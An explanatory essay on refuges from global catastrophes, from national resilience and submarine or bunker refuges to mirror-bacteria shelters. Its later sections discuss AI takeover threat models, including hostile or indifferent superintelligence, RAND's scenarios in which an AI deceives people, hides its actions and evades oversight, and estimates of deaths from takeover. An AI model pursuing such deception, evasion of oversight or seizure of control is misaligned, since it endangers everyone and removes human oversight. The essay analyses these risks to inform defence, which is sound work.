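New Zealand depends on imports because it has a modern economy with a small industrial base, not simply because it is remote. Vanuatu is remote too, but some of its people could probably return to traditional ways of living. Distance does make dependence harder to manage, because a country with no near neighbours has few places to turn when a supplier disappears. New Zealand would most obviously turn to Australia. Wilson and colleagues assume as a worst case that even trade with Australia ends, so shipments of fuel and medicines across the Tasman Sea could make a large difference.

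### Does any region do well against every hazard?

*No Place to Hide?* looks for the places most resilient to a wider set of hazards and finds none resilient to all of them. It sorts the hazards into three groups by what they damage. Nuclear war, large eruptions and asteroid impacts reduce sunlight. Cyberattacks, solar storms and nuclear explosions high above the atmosphere (whose electromagnetic pulse can disable electronics) destroy infrastructure, especially power grids. The third group is pandemics.

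The researchers searched a bibliographic database in October 2024 and found 3,200 documents. One reviewer screened the titles and abstracts, with spot-checks by colleagues, and kept 551. Further reading reduced these to 75. Specialists, who followed no common procedure, then added 77 that the search had missed, for a total of 152. The team recorded every trait that any document linked to resilience, even if only one mentioned it. They also counted how often documents named a country as resilient, and added countries that they thought had the right traits.

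Four traits appeared most consistently: isolation, self-sufficiency (particularly in food), good government, and decentralisation, so that one failure doesn't bring down a whole system. Good government included democracy, low inequality, low corruption and social trust. Australia appeared most often as a resilient country. Only Australia, New Zealand and Japan had evidence in their favour for all three groups of hazards, and the documents directly named only Australia in all three.

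| Hazards | Traits that help | Places the review favours | Some of their weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of sunlight | Southern location, varied climates, surplus food | Australia, then Argentina, Brazil and New Zealand | Active volcanoes in New Zealand; inequality and past political instability in Argentina and Brazil |
| Loss of infrastructure | Sturdy power grid, local resources, farms that need few inputs | Australia, New Zealand, Switzerland, Uruguay | Solar storms in New Zealand; small industrial base in Uruguay |
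| Pandemics | Borders that can close, good health care, public trust | Australia, New Zealand, Scandinavia, Canada, Switzerland | Dependence on trade in Australia and New Zealand; less isolation elsewhere |

Tasmania shows how a place can be safer from one hazard and more exposed to another. The review calls it a possible "refuge in a refuge" after a loss of sunlight, because it has a temperate climate and a lot of farming, and sea separates it from the mainland. But Tasmania, like all of New Zealand, lies in a zone where solar storms are more likely to damage power grids. Australia's alliance with the United States may deter attackers but could also make it a target in a nuclear war.

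Some traits help against one hazard and hurt against another. A country with a large industrial base can convert paper mills to make sugar when crops fail, but it probably relies more on digital systems and complex supply chains. Older power grids are less efficient but harder to disable remotely, and Ukraine returned its grid to manual control after Russian cyberattacks. Farms that use little fertiliser lose less when it runs out, but they produce less food to start with. Raising cattle is an inefficient way to feed people, but in an emergency people can eat the grain meant for the cattle and then eat the cattle.

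The country counts are weak evidence for a ranking because they depend on what researchers have chosen to study. The review acknowledges that a small group produced many of the papers on Australia and New Zealand. Boyd is an author of the review, of the study that picked out the five island nations, and of the Tambora and frost-resistant crop papers, so their agreement about New Zealand is not independent evidence. Uruguay may be just as promising, but few people have studied it.

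The review's list of traits also mixes exposure with vulnerability. The distinction matters for policy because governments can't change where their countries are. New Zealand will remain in the solar-storm zone and far from its suppliers, but it can store diesel and medicines, plant more wheat, and agree with Australia in advance on what each will send the other.

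## How much can refuges reduce the risk of extinction?

Stocks of diesel and medicine might be enough for most of New Zealand's five million people to survive a distant war. Avoiding human extinction would require far fewer survivors. Some researchers therefore propose refuges, such as bunkers, submarines and small islands, that would each keep a few hundred people alive through a global catastrophe.

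### Why a few hundred people could matter

If a catastrophe killed everyone outside a refuge for 1,000 people, the refuge would have saved only about one person in 8 million. But those survivors would prevent immediate extinction, and there might one day be billions of people again. Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, points out that someone who counts only deaths would see little difference between a disaster that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills 99.9%. He considers extinction a great harm beyond the deaths, because it prevents all future generations. Readers who give no weight to people who may never be born will probably see a refuge as a very expensive way to save 1,000 lives.

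A refuge can prevent extinction only if a disaster would otherwise leave too few survivors elsewhere. To estimate how often that might happen, Hanson assumes that the yearly chance of a disaster with severity *S* above some level *s* follows a power law:

*P*(*S* > *s*) = *k* × *s*⁻ᵅ

For deaths in wars, α is about 0.41, so wars ten times as deadly are only about 2.6 times rarer. He then has to guess what happens when the severity approaches the whole world population, *T*. If everyone can withstand about the same amount, a disaster slightly worse than one that kills most people will kill them all. Hanson's figures give that roughly one chance in a thousand each year. But if people differ greatly in where they live, what they have stored and how healthy they are, the number of deaths, *D*, might follow

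1/*D* = 1/*S* + 1/*T*

A disaster of severity *T* then kills half of humanity, and one nine times as severe kills 90%. The yearly chance that fewer than 100 people survive is about one in 500,000. Both numbers are extrapolations, because no war has killed most of humanity. The large gap between them comes from an assumption about how much people vary, and refuges would deliberately increase that variation.

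### How many survivors would be enough?

Hanson assumes that humanity needs 100 survivors, because genetic studies suggest that groups of about 70 people settled Polynesia and the Americas. Jebari (2014), in *Existential Risks*, uses a minimum of 80, based on one of the same studies. Turchin and Green, in *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* (2017), quote the "50/500 rule" from ecology, under which a species needs about 50 members to avoid harmful inbreeding in the short term and 500 to keep enough genetic variety to adapt later. Only fertile members count, so a group with children and old people would have to be larger.

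These estimates assume favourable conditions. Hanson's 100 people live close together in a healthy environment and have supplies for the transition. If the survivors were scattered around the world and couldn't reach one another, he thinks it might take many thousands. The settlers of Polynesia and the Americas also had the skills they needed and found land that could feed them, whereas survivors of a catastrophe might know only city life and find the fields frozen when they emerge. Geneticists can study only the groups that succeeded, and other groups of 70 may have died out.

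Inbreeding may not be the main danger. Turchin and Green cite research in which the children of first cousins have birth defects at 1.3 to 1.6 times the normal rate of about 3%. Frozen sperm, eggs or embryos could add genetic variety, and Hanson suggests that with sufficiently reliable technology, one fertile woman might be enough. Accidents are harder to guard against, because one fire or bad winter could reduce a group of 80 to below the minimum.

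A hundred people might preserve the species. Hanson expects them to start again by hunting and gathering, and to regain today's population and productivity within 20,000 years. Keeping modern industry and technology going would take far more people. Baum and Adams think China could do it alone, but they don't give a minimum population.

### What would a purpose-built refuge look like?

Hanson imagines a refuge of secret rooms deep in a mine, with ample supplies, a way to watch the surface and a way to block the entrance. Blocking the entrance matters because desperate people might loot the refuge as society collapses. He expects that collapse to kill many of those who survive the disaster itself, and in his example only one in fifty of them lives through it. He would fill the refuge with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers and the tools they use, since machines would soon break and most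 books would have little practical use.

Jebari would have people living in the refuges all the time, because anyone who entered after an outbreak began might bring in a pathogen that had not yet caused symptoms. Each refuge would hold about 150 people aged 18 to 40, who would serve for a year or so after a few weeks in quarantine. They would grow food indoors, using power from a small nuclear reactor, and could stay inside for decades. Unlike Hanson, he would stock solar cells, manufacturing equipment, practical manuals and a database of science and culture, so that the survivors could restore an industrial society.

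To give a rough idea of cost, Jebari compares his refuge with an Ohio-class submarine, a nuclear-powered US missile submarine with a crew of 155, which he prices at $2 billion. A refuge that cost ten times as much would still be far cheaper than a Moon colony for 80 people, which he estimates would cost about $700 billion.

Regularly rotating the crew creates problems that the design doesn't fully solve. Each change gives a slow-acting pathogen another chance to enter, and a few weeks of quarantine might not be long enough to detect it. Jebari also wants the location to be a state secret, which would be hard to keep because about 3,000 people would have lived there after 20 years.

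Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, set a more demanding standard called *surface independence*. A surface-independent refuge is completely isolated from the Earth's surface, whether underground, underwater or in space. This protects its inhabitants from the catastrophe and from hostile survivors, but makes it harder to supply food and remove heat. Stored food takes up space, and growing plants may require some contact with the surface. Baum and colleagues suggest making food chemically, which uses less energy than growing it but may be less pleasant to eat. An underground refuge would overheat unless its builders ran pipes into the surrounding rock, put it near flowing groundwater or built it in ice.

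Submarines already solve some of these problems, since the sea carries away their heat and they make their own oxygen and fresh water. Turchin and Green calculate that replacing the 24 missiles on an Ohio-class submarine would free 1,416 tonnes for supplies. At 5 kilograms per person per day, those supplies would last the crew five years. Turchin and Green think that is also about the longest a submarine could go without an overhaul in port, but the longest a submarine is known to have stayed underwater is only about three months.

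They estimate that converting an old submarine into a refuge would cost between $100 million and $1 billion, and building a new one for the purpose about $2 billion. For $1 million to $100 million, navies could prepare submarines already in service by adding more women to the crews and carrying seeds, educational books and survival equipment. The same two researchers suggest in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* that a submarine crew could start rebuilding on a remote island with fertile land, a harbour, hills high enough to escape tsunamis and, ideally, 100 to 1,000 residents. The world has about a million islands, but few meet all the researchers' criteria.

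### Do we already have enough refuges?

Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, describes building a refuge as a bet that a global catastrophe will happen, that the people inside will survive it, and that they will be able to help civilisation recover when people outside could not do so alone.

Beckstead argues that existing shelters and communities already provide much of the protection that refuges would offer. Switzerland has shelter spaces for its whole population, with food for four and a half months. US nuclear submarines typically carry more than 100 people and can stay underwater for more than 90 days. More than 100 peoples live largely without outside contact and know how to survive without modern supplies. He thinks it would be very hard for any catastrophe that refuges could mitigate to kill all these peoples at once.

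Most proposed catastrophes don't meet all the conditions for a refuge to prevent extinction. Hostile AI and some physics accidents are "overkill", because people in refuges would die too. Earthquakes and hurricanes are "underkill", because plenty of people would survive without refuges. Climate change and gamma-ray bursts could damage the environment for longer than anyone could stay inside.

The value of refuges is harder to judge for nuclear war, asteroids and large eruptions, because these might cause a global food crisis. A refuge would hold only a tiny share of the world's remaining food, but its stores might save a few people if hungry people elsewhere shared or fought over everything they had. An armed group that seized a grain store might do just as well. After a social collapse, a refuge might help by keeping skilled people, food and tools together. Beckstead considers isolation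 and coordination the most promising benefits and says they may deserve further analysis.

He finds only two hazards that might leave the people in a refuge as the sole survivors, and doubts that either would. One is a pandemic engineered to kill everyone. The other is a cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon designed to spread long-lasting radioactivity. He would rather spend money on biosecurity, nuclear security, general stocks of food and tools, and ways to increase food production quickly in a crisis.

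Turchin and Green agree with Beckstead that most catastrophes would be too small or too large for refuges to matter. By their rough calculation, about 97% of the asteroid impacts they consider would be too small and 0.1% too large, which leaves about 3% where a submarine refuge could make the difference. But they think Beckstead underestimates engineered pandemics, particularly if someone released several diseases at once. They guess that submarines would have a 1% to 10% chance of securing human survival, depending on the event. *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* replies that even a one-percentage-point gain is worth considering, and cites Jebari's point that refuges could pass on culture and bring scattered survivors together.

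Beckstead also considers only one catastrophe at a time, so he leaves out cases where a second disaster strikes the survivors of the first. He acknowledges that isolated peoples might be less likely to rebuild an advanced civilisation, so counting them as refuges is more reasonable if the aim is only to save the species.

Beckstead's argument is convincing for most of the hazards on his list. It is weaker for hazards nobody has thought of, because he assumes these would resemble the known ones. Mirror bacteria may be a counterexample, because they could reach even peoples who never meet outsiders, and submarine crews would face them when their food ran out. Beckstead considered a disease that spread through the environment but treated it as a remote possibility. If the warnings about mirror bacteria are right, people in a well-sealed shelter might be the only survivors.

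### More refuges or more kinds of refuge?

The following calculation is illustrative. Suppose one event defeats every refuge with probability *c*, which is not the *c* in Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' formula for extinction. Otherwise, each of *n* refuges fails independently with probability *q*. The probability that they all fail is

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *qⁿ*

The table shows the result when *q* is 0.5.

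| Number of refuges | *c* = 0 | *c* = 0.1 | *c* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 55% | 60% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 12.8% | 22.5% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10.1% | 20.1% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 10.0% | 20.0% |

If the refuges are independent, going from five to ten cuts the chance that all of them fail from 3.1% to 0.1%. If *c* is 0.2, the same expansion cuts that chance only from 22.5% to 20.1%, and no number of refuges can bring it below 20%. Halving *c* to 0.1 lowers the chance that all of them fail to 12.8% with just five refuges.

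A common-cause failure occurs when one event makes several safeguards fail. Jebari's remedy, taken from safety engineering, is that each barrier should be sufficient by itself, independent of the others, and as different from them as possible. Ten identical submarines would fall well short of this, because they would share any design fault and might rely on the same docks. Ten islands with separate governments could still all lose sunlight because of the same event.

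Variety among refuges can therefore matter more than their number. Turchin and Green suggest a fleet of submarines with several designs, in which small ones with strong titanium hulls could survive shock waves and larger ones could support people for longer in a contaminated world. In their paper on islands, they favour high ground near the poles for a period of extreme heat and the tropics for a nuclear winter. *No Place to Hide?* supports this approach, since it found no region resilient to every hazard.

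A drawback of variety is that some designs will be worse than the best one. Suppose that varying the designs of five refuges raises *q* from 0.5 to 0.6 but lowers *c* from 0.2 to 0.1. The chance that all five fail is then 17.0%, compared with 22.5% for five identical refuges. But no mixture of designs can remove the part of *c* that comes from hazards such as vacuum decay.

In terms of the formula, Beckstead's objection is that the world already has so many shelters, crews and remote communities that *qⁿ* may be very small. Another refuge would then be useful mainly if it could survive something that none of the existing ones could.

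### Could cheap shelters keep out mirror bacteria?

*CBR Threat protection* (2020), US government guidance on chemical, biological and radiological threats, explains how a sealed room can stay ventilated. In what it calls a Class 1 safe room, a fan draws in outside air through a filter, which prevents carbon dioxide from building up. The fan also keeps the pressure inside higher than outside, so air leaks out through the cracks and contaminated air can't seep in. A Class 2 room also filters its air, but it has little or no extra pressure, so it can't stop contaminated air from leaking in.

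A few people want to use the same principle against mirror bacteria. The price in *A mirror bio shelter might cost as little as $10,000* is per person and excludes labour, so the materials for 100 people would cost about $1 million. *Last Line of Defense*, another version of the proposal, aims for "14-log" protection, which would let through one particle in 100 trillion (10¹⁴). It expresses moderate confidence in the design and the cost, but less about how mirror life would develop in the real world.

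Another illustrative calculation shows the reason for such strong filtration. Suppose each of the 100 people needs 10 cubic metres of air an hour, and each cubic metre of outside air contains a million mirror cells. About 9 trillion cells would then reach the filters every year. A standard HEPA filter stops at least 99.97% of particles but could still let in more than 2 billion of them a year. With 13-log protection, about one cell would get through each year, and with 14-log protection, about one every 11 years.

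Filters in series have achieved 13-log reductions (a factor of 10 trillion) under controlled conditions at Los Alamos. That result covers only the filters, and a real shelter could also fail because of leaks around doors and seams, human error, or a loss of power to the fans. Supporters suggest testing whole shelters with harmless fine dust, which would at least show whether particles can get in, and would not expose anyone to bacteria.

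*Surviving mirror life*, a manual for adapting ordinary buildings, suggests keeping most houses at least 25 pascals above the outside pressure. That is about the pressure of a 23-kilometre-an-hour wind blowing straight at a wall, and the manual says especially windy places may need more. It assumes people have at least two weeks' warning before anyone releases mirror life, which they would not have if the release went unnoticed.

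People in a shelter would need safe water and food as well as clean air. *A mirror bio shelter might cost as little as $10,000* recommends drawing water from old aquifers, because heating might not make heavily contaminated water safe enough over long periods. Surface water can take more than a century to reach these aquifers in significant amounts. One reader of *Last Line of Defense* objected that the main threat is to the biosphere and the food supply, which a shelter does not protect. To meet this objection, people would have to grow food inside for years, and indoor farming is why Jebari's refuge needs a nuclear reactor. Even the shelter's supporters doubt that humanity could stay inside until the problem went away.

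The best argument for these shelters is that they don't depend on knowing the pathogen in advance. *The four pillars* argues that a defence based on a list of known threats will eventually fail against a determined attacker. It notes that most such lists would probably have missed mirror bacteria, and that the Soviet weapons programme worked on plague resistant to more than 15 kinds of antibiotics. A filter works by stopping particles, so antibiotic resistance doesn't help a pathogen get through. Such shelters could lower *c*, unless they all had the same faulty filter.

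### Refuges or prevention?

If prevention and refuges would cut the risk of extinction by the same amount at the same cost, prevention is much better because it also saves the people who would never get into a refuge. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe that would kill 4 billion people is 1%, and the chance that it would then cause extinction is also 1%. Halving either number cuts the risk of extinction from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000. But if we count only people alive today, halving the chance of the catastrophe saves about 20 million lives on average, while halving the chance that it ends in extinction saves about 200,000.

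A refuge may still be worthwhile if it is cheap or if prevention is unlikely to succeed. Preventing a mirror-life disaster requires every capable laboratory not to make the organism, but one group can build a shelter without anyone else's agreement. Even so, someone who co-wrote *Last Line of Defense* thinks most effort should go into prevention for now. Turchin and Green call refuges "Plan B" and warn that a large programme could take money from better projects. Small changes to existing submarines seem easier to justify than a new fleet, because they would cost at most about $100 million.

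Someone would also have to decide who gets in. Private shelters admit people who can pay, and one US company had received about 25,000 applications for 6,000 planned places by 2012. Government bunkers protect officials. Mount Weather, in the United States, was originally for men only, so its occupants could not have repopulated the Earth. Jebari would choose people at random, as for jury service, and exclude those who seemed likely to cope badly or behave antisocially. This is fairer than selling places, but his age limit would still exclude most of the population. The people inside would have to keep everyone else out, perhaps including their own relatives.

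Protection might also make leaders more reckless. A president who expected to survive a nuclear war might be more willing to risk one. If bunkers halved the chance that a war caused extinction but made leaders twice as likely to start one, the risk of extinction would stay the same and the expected number of deaths would roughly double.

Hanson, Jebari and Beckstead don't examine this effect, and history is a poor test of it. Beckstead lists nine countries with bunkers meant to keep a government running, including the United States, Russia, Britain and France. The absence of nuclear war between nuclear powers doesn't show how those countries' leaders would have behaved without bunkers. Leaders may not feel very safe even with them, since Beckstead notes that they might not have time to get inside before the missiles arrived. A leader who did survive would still have lost most of the country.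 These are reasons to expect a small effect, but they don't establish its size.

The danger depends partly on who controls the refuge. Under Jebari's lottery, a leader would have no better chance of a place than anyone else. Turchin and Green worry about someone who wants to cause a catastrophe and be its only survivor. They think such a person would be unlikely to get hold of a nuclear submarine but could dig a bunker.

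## Could anyone stay unexposed to a misaligned superintelligence?

A misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with human interests, might be able to find and kill every submarine crew and remote islander. A person who wanted to be the only survivor of a catastrophe would struggle to do this. In Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' terms, such a superintelligence is an agency risk.

Distance protects people from a capable agent only while the agent can't reach them or reaching them isn't worth the effort. Suppose an army occupies a country but ignores a village high in the mountains, because its trucks can't climb the track and the village has nothing the general wants. If the army acquires helicopters, only the general's lack of interest protects the villagers, and that protection will end if a geologist finds copper under their fields.

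An agent can also keep looking. If a system has a 1% chance each year of finding a particular refuge, the refuge has a 37% chance of staying hidden for 100 years and a 5% chance for 300. With ten such refuges, the chance that at least one is still hidden is about 40% after 300 years and about one in 2,300 after 1,000 years. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the searches are independent, and an agent that found one refuge might learn from it how to find the others. Jebari's secret refuge would be especially hard to hide because it would have many former residents.

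### Hostile, indifferent and controlling systems

Cooke gives an "actively malevolent" superintelligence as an example of a hazard that might expose everyone. A superintelligence could also be dangerous without being malevolent, and what people are exposed to depends on its goals.

A *hostile* system aims to kill people, either as a goal in itself or because they might interfere with its plans. *But why would the AI kill us?* suggests that a system might kill people to stop them creating other AIs. A system that kills for its own security might leave people in hiding alone once the survivors are too few and too poor to build a computer, but one that aims for human extinction has a reason to hunt down every survivor.

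People could also supply the hostile goal. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) imagines a doomsday cultist who asks a superintelligence to design and release a deadly virus. His real example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leaders tried to bring about an apocalypse that they expected their members to survive. The cult had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, and a historian he quotes says that police found enough sarin to kill over four million people. A superintelligence that helped such a cult would not be misaligned with its users, but everyone else would be as exposed as they would be to a misaligned one.

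An *indifferent* system doesn't care about people but takes over the land, energy or atmosphere they need. Similarly, Nielsen notes in a passage about people's desire for power that colonial powers destroyed or oppressed indigenous populations, often out of indifference rather than malice. An indifferent system would not need to find people to harm them. If its factories and computers released as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun, the planet would warm by about 50°C, by a rough calculation, and no island would escape. Releasing that much heat would take about 6,000 times as much energy as humanity uses today, but an industry that started at today's level and doubled its energy use every year would get there in about 13 years.

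A *controlling* system seizes power and leaves people alive. It might never interfere with the island of 40,000 people who grow their own food and import diesel, or it might withhold the diesel until they did what it wanted. Either way, they would have lost any say in what happens to the world, and they would stay alive only as long as the system allowed it.

| System | Exposure to death | Exposure to loss of control | What remoteness could do |
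|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | Everyone it can find | Everyone | Delay discovery, or make a small group not worth pursuing |
| Indifferent | People in places it uses, or everyone if it changes the whole planet | Everyone | Gain time while it uses other places first |
| Controlling | Perhaps nobody, for as long as it spares people | Everyone | Keep it out of daily life for a while |

The same system could belong in different rows at different times. It might kill millions of people to gain power and then have no further reason to harm the survivors, or leave people alone for a century and then need their land.

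### The case that no refuge would hold

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the best-known case that everyone would die, in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *Book Review*, a sympathetic summary, stresses that they mean "everyone" literally, and that the claim applies if someone builds a superintelligence with anything close to current techniques under anything like present conditions. The reviewer agrees with the claim but would add "probably".

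The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* finds three explicit premises in the book:

1. A superintelligent AI would be capable of destroying humanity if it wanted to.
2. It would almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect.
3. All existing plans to prevent this are clearly doomed.

The Argument also finds premises that the book relies on but barely defends. One is that nobody can build a superintelligence in the near term without giving it the power to develop and pursue long-term goals. If someone could build a system that only answered questions, the second premise would be much weaker.

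To conclude from these premises that no refuge would hold, one also has to assume that the side effect would reach every place where people could live. Yudkowsky and Soares supply this step on the book's website, in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, where they say the most likely outcome is that the AI consumes the Earth for resources in pursuit of some end. That would include a bunker under the Alps and the sea around a submarine, so in their main scenario an indifferent AI would kill people in hiding without searching for them.

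Yudkowsky and Soares say their title does not express complete certainty, and compare it to a warning to a friend who is lifting a vial of poison. They still think the AI would be overwhelmingly more likely to kill everyone than to keep people alive.

A refuge seems to have its best chance of surviving if the step about resources is wrong. A system whose goal is to get as much as possible of something, such as computing power, can always use more raw material. A system with a goal that it can complete might stop while most of the planet was still habitable. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires the first kind to be much more likely, and nobody has built either kind to test this.

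### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

The American research organisation RAND was more sceptical in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025). Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the project, describes its method in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed. They then tried to disprove this using nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count a collapse that left survivors as extinction.

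Vermeer thinks some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, and that they could repopulate the world. The fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. Dispersal helps people survive because, if an attacker spread the warheads evenly over the world's land, each would have to cover about 12,000 square kilometres. A real attacker would aim at cities and kill far more people, but would then have fewer warheads for the countryside.

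Pathogens came closer to causing extinction. Vermeer says a few thousand people could eventually revive the species, so even a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than enough survivors. But the team thought a combination of pathogens could probably reach nearly 100% lethality, and an AI could spread them around the world quickly. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to infect them or kill them in some other way. *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (The Sociable, 2025), which quotes the report at length, says RAND could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out.

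The climate scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Carbon dioxide alone would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But industry can also make much more powerful greenhouse gases that last for hundreds or thousands of years. According to Vermeer, a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic the world makes each year, would leave nowhere on Earth habitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat", though the researchers were unsure what part AI would play. These gases would reach isolated communities without anyone having to find them.

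RAND also considered combinations of threats. If an AI fired nuclear weapons at the population centres that survived its pathogen, the pathogen would not have to kill more than 99% of people. A small surviving population would also be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe.

The team concluded that an AI would need four things, and that its attempt would fail if it lacked any of them:

1. the objective of causing human extinction;
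2. control over key physical systems, such as missile launchers or chemical plants;
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to hide what it was doing;
4. the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers.

The fourth requirement means the AI itself may be exposed through dependence. A pandemic that killed the staff of power stations and data centres might shut the AI down before it had found the last human communities. Today's systems would certainly face this problem.

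Vermeer accepts that someone could create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. He therefore disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares less than his headline, "Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?", might suggest. But unlike them, he doesn't want to stop the development of superintelligence, because he doesn't think people should give up AI's likely benefits to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. He would rather reduce nuclear stockpiles, restrict the powerful greenhouse gases, improve pandemic surveillance and fund AI safety research.

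### Where the two arguments part

RAND treats gaining control of physical systems and becoming independent of human maintainers as obstacles an AI would have to overcome, while Yudkowsky and Soares assume a system that has already overcome them or easily could. RAND's analysis is therefore good evidence that a system which depends on human engineers would find it hard to kill the last few thousand people. It is much weaker evidence about a system that runs its own mines, factories and power stations.

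The RAND report and Yudkowsky and Soares also disagree about whether extinction would have to be intended. The RAND report says that extinction would not be plausible in its three scenarios unless an actor intentionally sought it. In Yudkowsky and Soares's main scenario, people die because the AI uses the Earth for something else. RAND did not analyse this kind of industrial expansion, against which dispersal gives the least protection.

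The choice of weapons is another difference. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* points out that RAND gives no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods people already know. The criticism is fair, but it is very hard to test whether a superintelligence would think of something else. The reply gives no example of such a method, and one reader asked for one.

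The Observatory's main objection is that an AI doesn't have to kill many people to take control, and that once it has control, it can cause extinction by any means and over any period. Its example is the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the country's population of nine million. This figure leaves out the soldiers who died in the preceding days of fighting, and Germany had an army to occupy the country afterwards. But the example shows why the number of people a weapon can kill isn't enough to predict how easily a government will surrender.

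The same reader replied that the Observatory had unfairly changed the question, because RAND set out to study extinction, not loss of control. RAND did ask about extinction, but the order of events still matters for refuges. An isolated community that keeps out a pandemic for two years may have saved itself if the AI runs out of electricity in that time, but two years may make no difference if the AI has already secured its own power supply.

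Current systems don't meet these conditions. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, cited in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), said that today's systems could not cause humanity to lose control. They would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Axios adds that AI agents have recently acted autonomously and maliciously in ways that resemble early versions of this. An AI may gain physical reach partly through machines that people buy for other reasons. A separate RAND paper warns that millions of robots could one day be a software update away from "embodying AI-enabled adversaries".

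### Would Mars be far enough?

Elon Musk, the founder of SpaceX, met Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, at a conference in 2012, and Hassabis later visited SpaceX's rocket factory. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023) gives Hassabis's account of their conversation. Musk explained that people on Mars might preserve human consciousness if the Earth suffered a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation. Hassabis told him to add artificial intelligence to the list of threats.

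*Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times investigation by Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), gives a sharper version, which Gizmodo quotes. In it, Hassabis says the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people to Mars and destroy them there too. Musk had apparently not thought of this, and he invested in DeepMind soon afterwards.

The investor Peter Thiel has said that Musk came to believe in 2024 that the US government and "woke AI" would follow people to Mars. UnHerd (2025), which reports this, links the change of mind to a conversation with Hassabis. If that was their 2012 conversation, it took place about 12 years before Musk changed his mind. Thiel was also describing someone else's beliefs, and he seems to have been talking about Mars as a political refuge as much as a physical one.

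A self-sufficient colony on Mars would have no physical exposure to a pandemic on Earth if it stopped accepting visitors. It would also escape a nuclear winter, the greenhouse gases in RAND's scenario and the waste heat of factories on Earth. In this respect it would meet Baum and colleagues' standard of surface independence better than any bunker could.

The colony would be much less secure against an agent. A spacecraft takes six to nine months to reach Mars, but a radio signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes. If the colony's computers accepted messages or software updates from Earth, a hostile system might not need to send a spacecraft. The colonists would depend on machines for air, so an attacker would only have to disable those machines. The colonists could cut off all communication, but they would then lose technical help from Earth, and a colony that still needed spare parts would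 also be exposed through dependence.

An indifferent system might leave Mars alone for years because Earth has more industry and is easier to reach. But Mars has metals and sunlight, and a system that acquired resources without limit would eventually take those too. The delay would help colonists there if they could use it to build defences or if the system on Earth broke down. They would also have to avoid building a misaligned superintelligence of their own.

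### How many people would die in a takeover?

Warnings about AI often combine outcomes that differ greatly in who survives. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) call an event "omnicidal" if it kills all or almost all humans, and killing "almost all" could still leave thousands alive.

Ryan Greenblatt tries to put numbers on these outcomes in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He defines a takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power, so everyone alive would be exposed to loss of control. He then guesses that a takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing extinction within 300 years. In the other 75% of cases, he expects an average of about 35% of people to die. The expected share of people who die is therefore

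0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

or about half. This is an average over very different outcomes, and in some of them almost nobody dies. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and speculative. He also counts some changes to living people as deaths, for instance if an AI rewired everyone's brain to approve of it.

He estimates that industrial expansion has about a 15% chance of causing extinction, and an active wish to kill people about 4%. If expansion doesn't cause extinction, he gives the takeover itself about a 5% chance of doing so, because an AI might kill people to gain or keep power.

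The estimate for industrial expansion depends on how much an AI would have to give up to spare people. Greenblatt thinks keeping them alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and would take well under a billionth of the resources an AI could eventually reach in space. Even a very slight wish to keep people alive could therefore be enough to save them. He puts the chance of such a wish at 85%, either because the AI cares a little or because others, such as aliens it meets later, might reward it. He allows a 20% chance that the wish isn't enough, for example because rival AIs are racing to expand. The chance that a slight wish exists and is enough is then 0.85 × 0.8, or about 70%.

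Critics dispute the 85%. One reader on Redwood's site would go no higher than 10–15%. If that figure replaces the 85% in Greenblatt's calculation, the chance falls from about 70% to between 8% and 12%. Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion would then be close to correct for any AI that wanted to expand quickly.

Another objection, in the discussion under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, is that a billionth of the reachable universe could still be a whole galaxy. Someone who likes peaches much more than apples doesn't spend 1% of their fruit budget on apples, and an AI that slightly prefers a world with humans might still prefer an extra galaxy. Greenblatt replied that he means the kind of caring that would lead an AI to give up the galaxy, and that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one. Neither side has much evidence about whether an AI would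 resemble people in this way.

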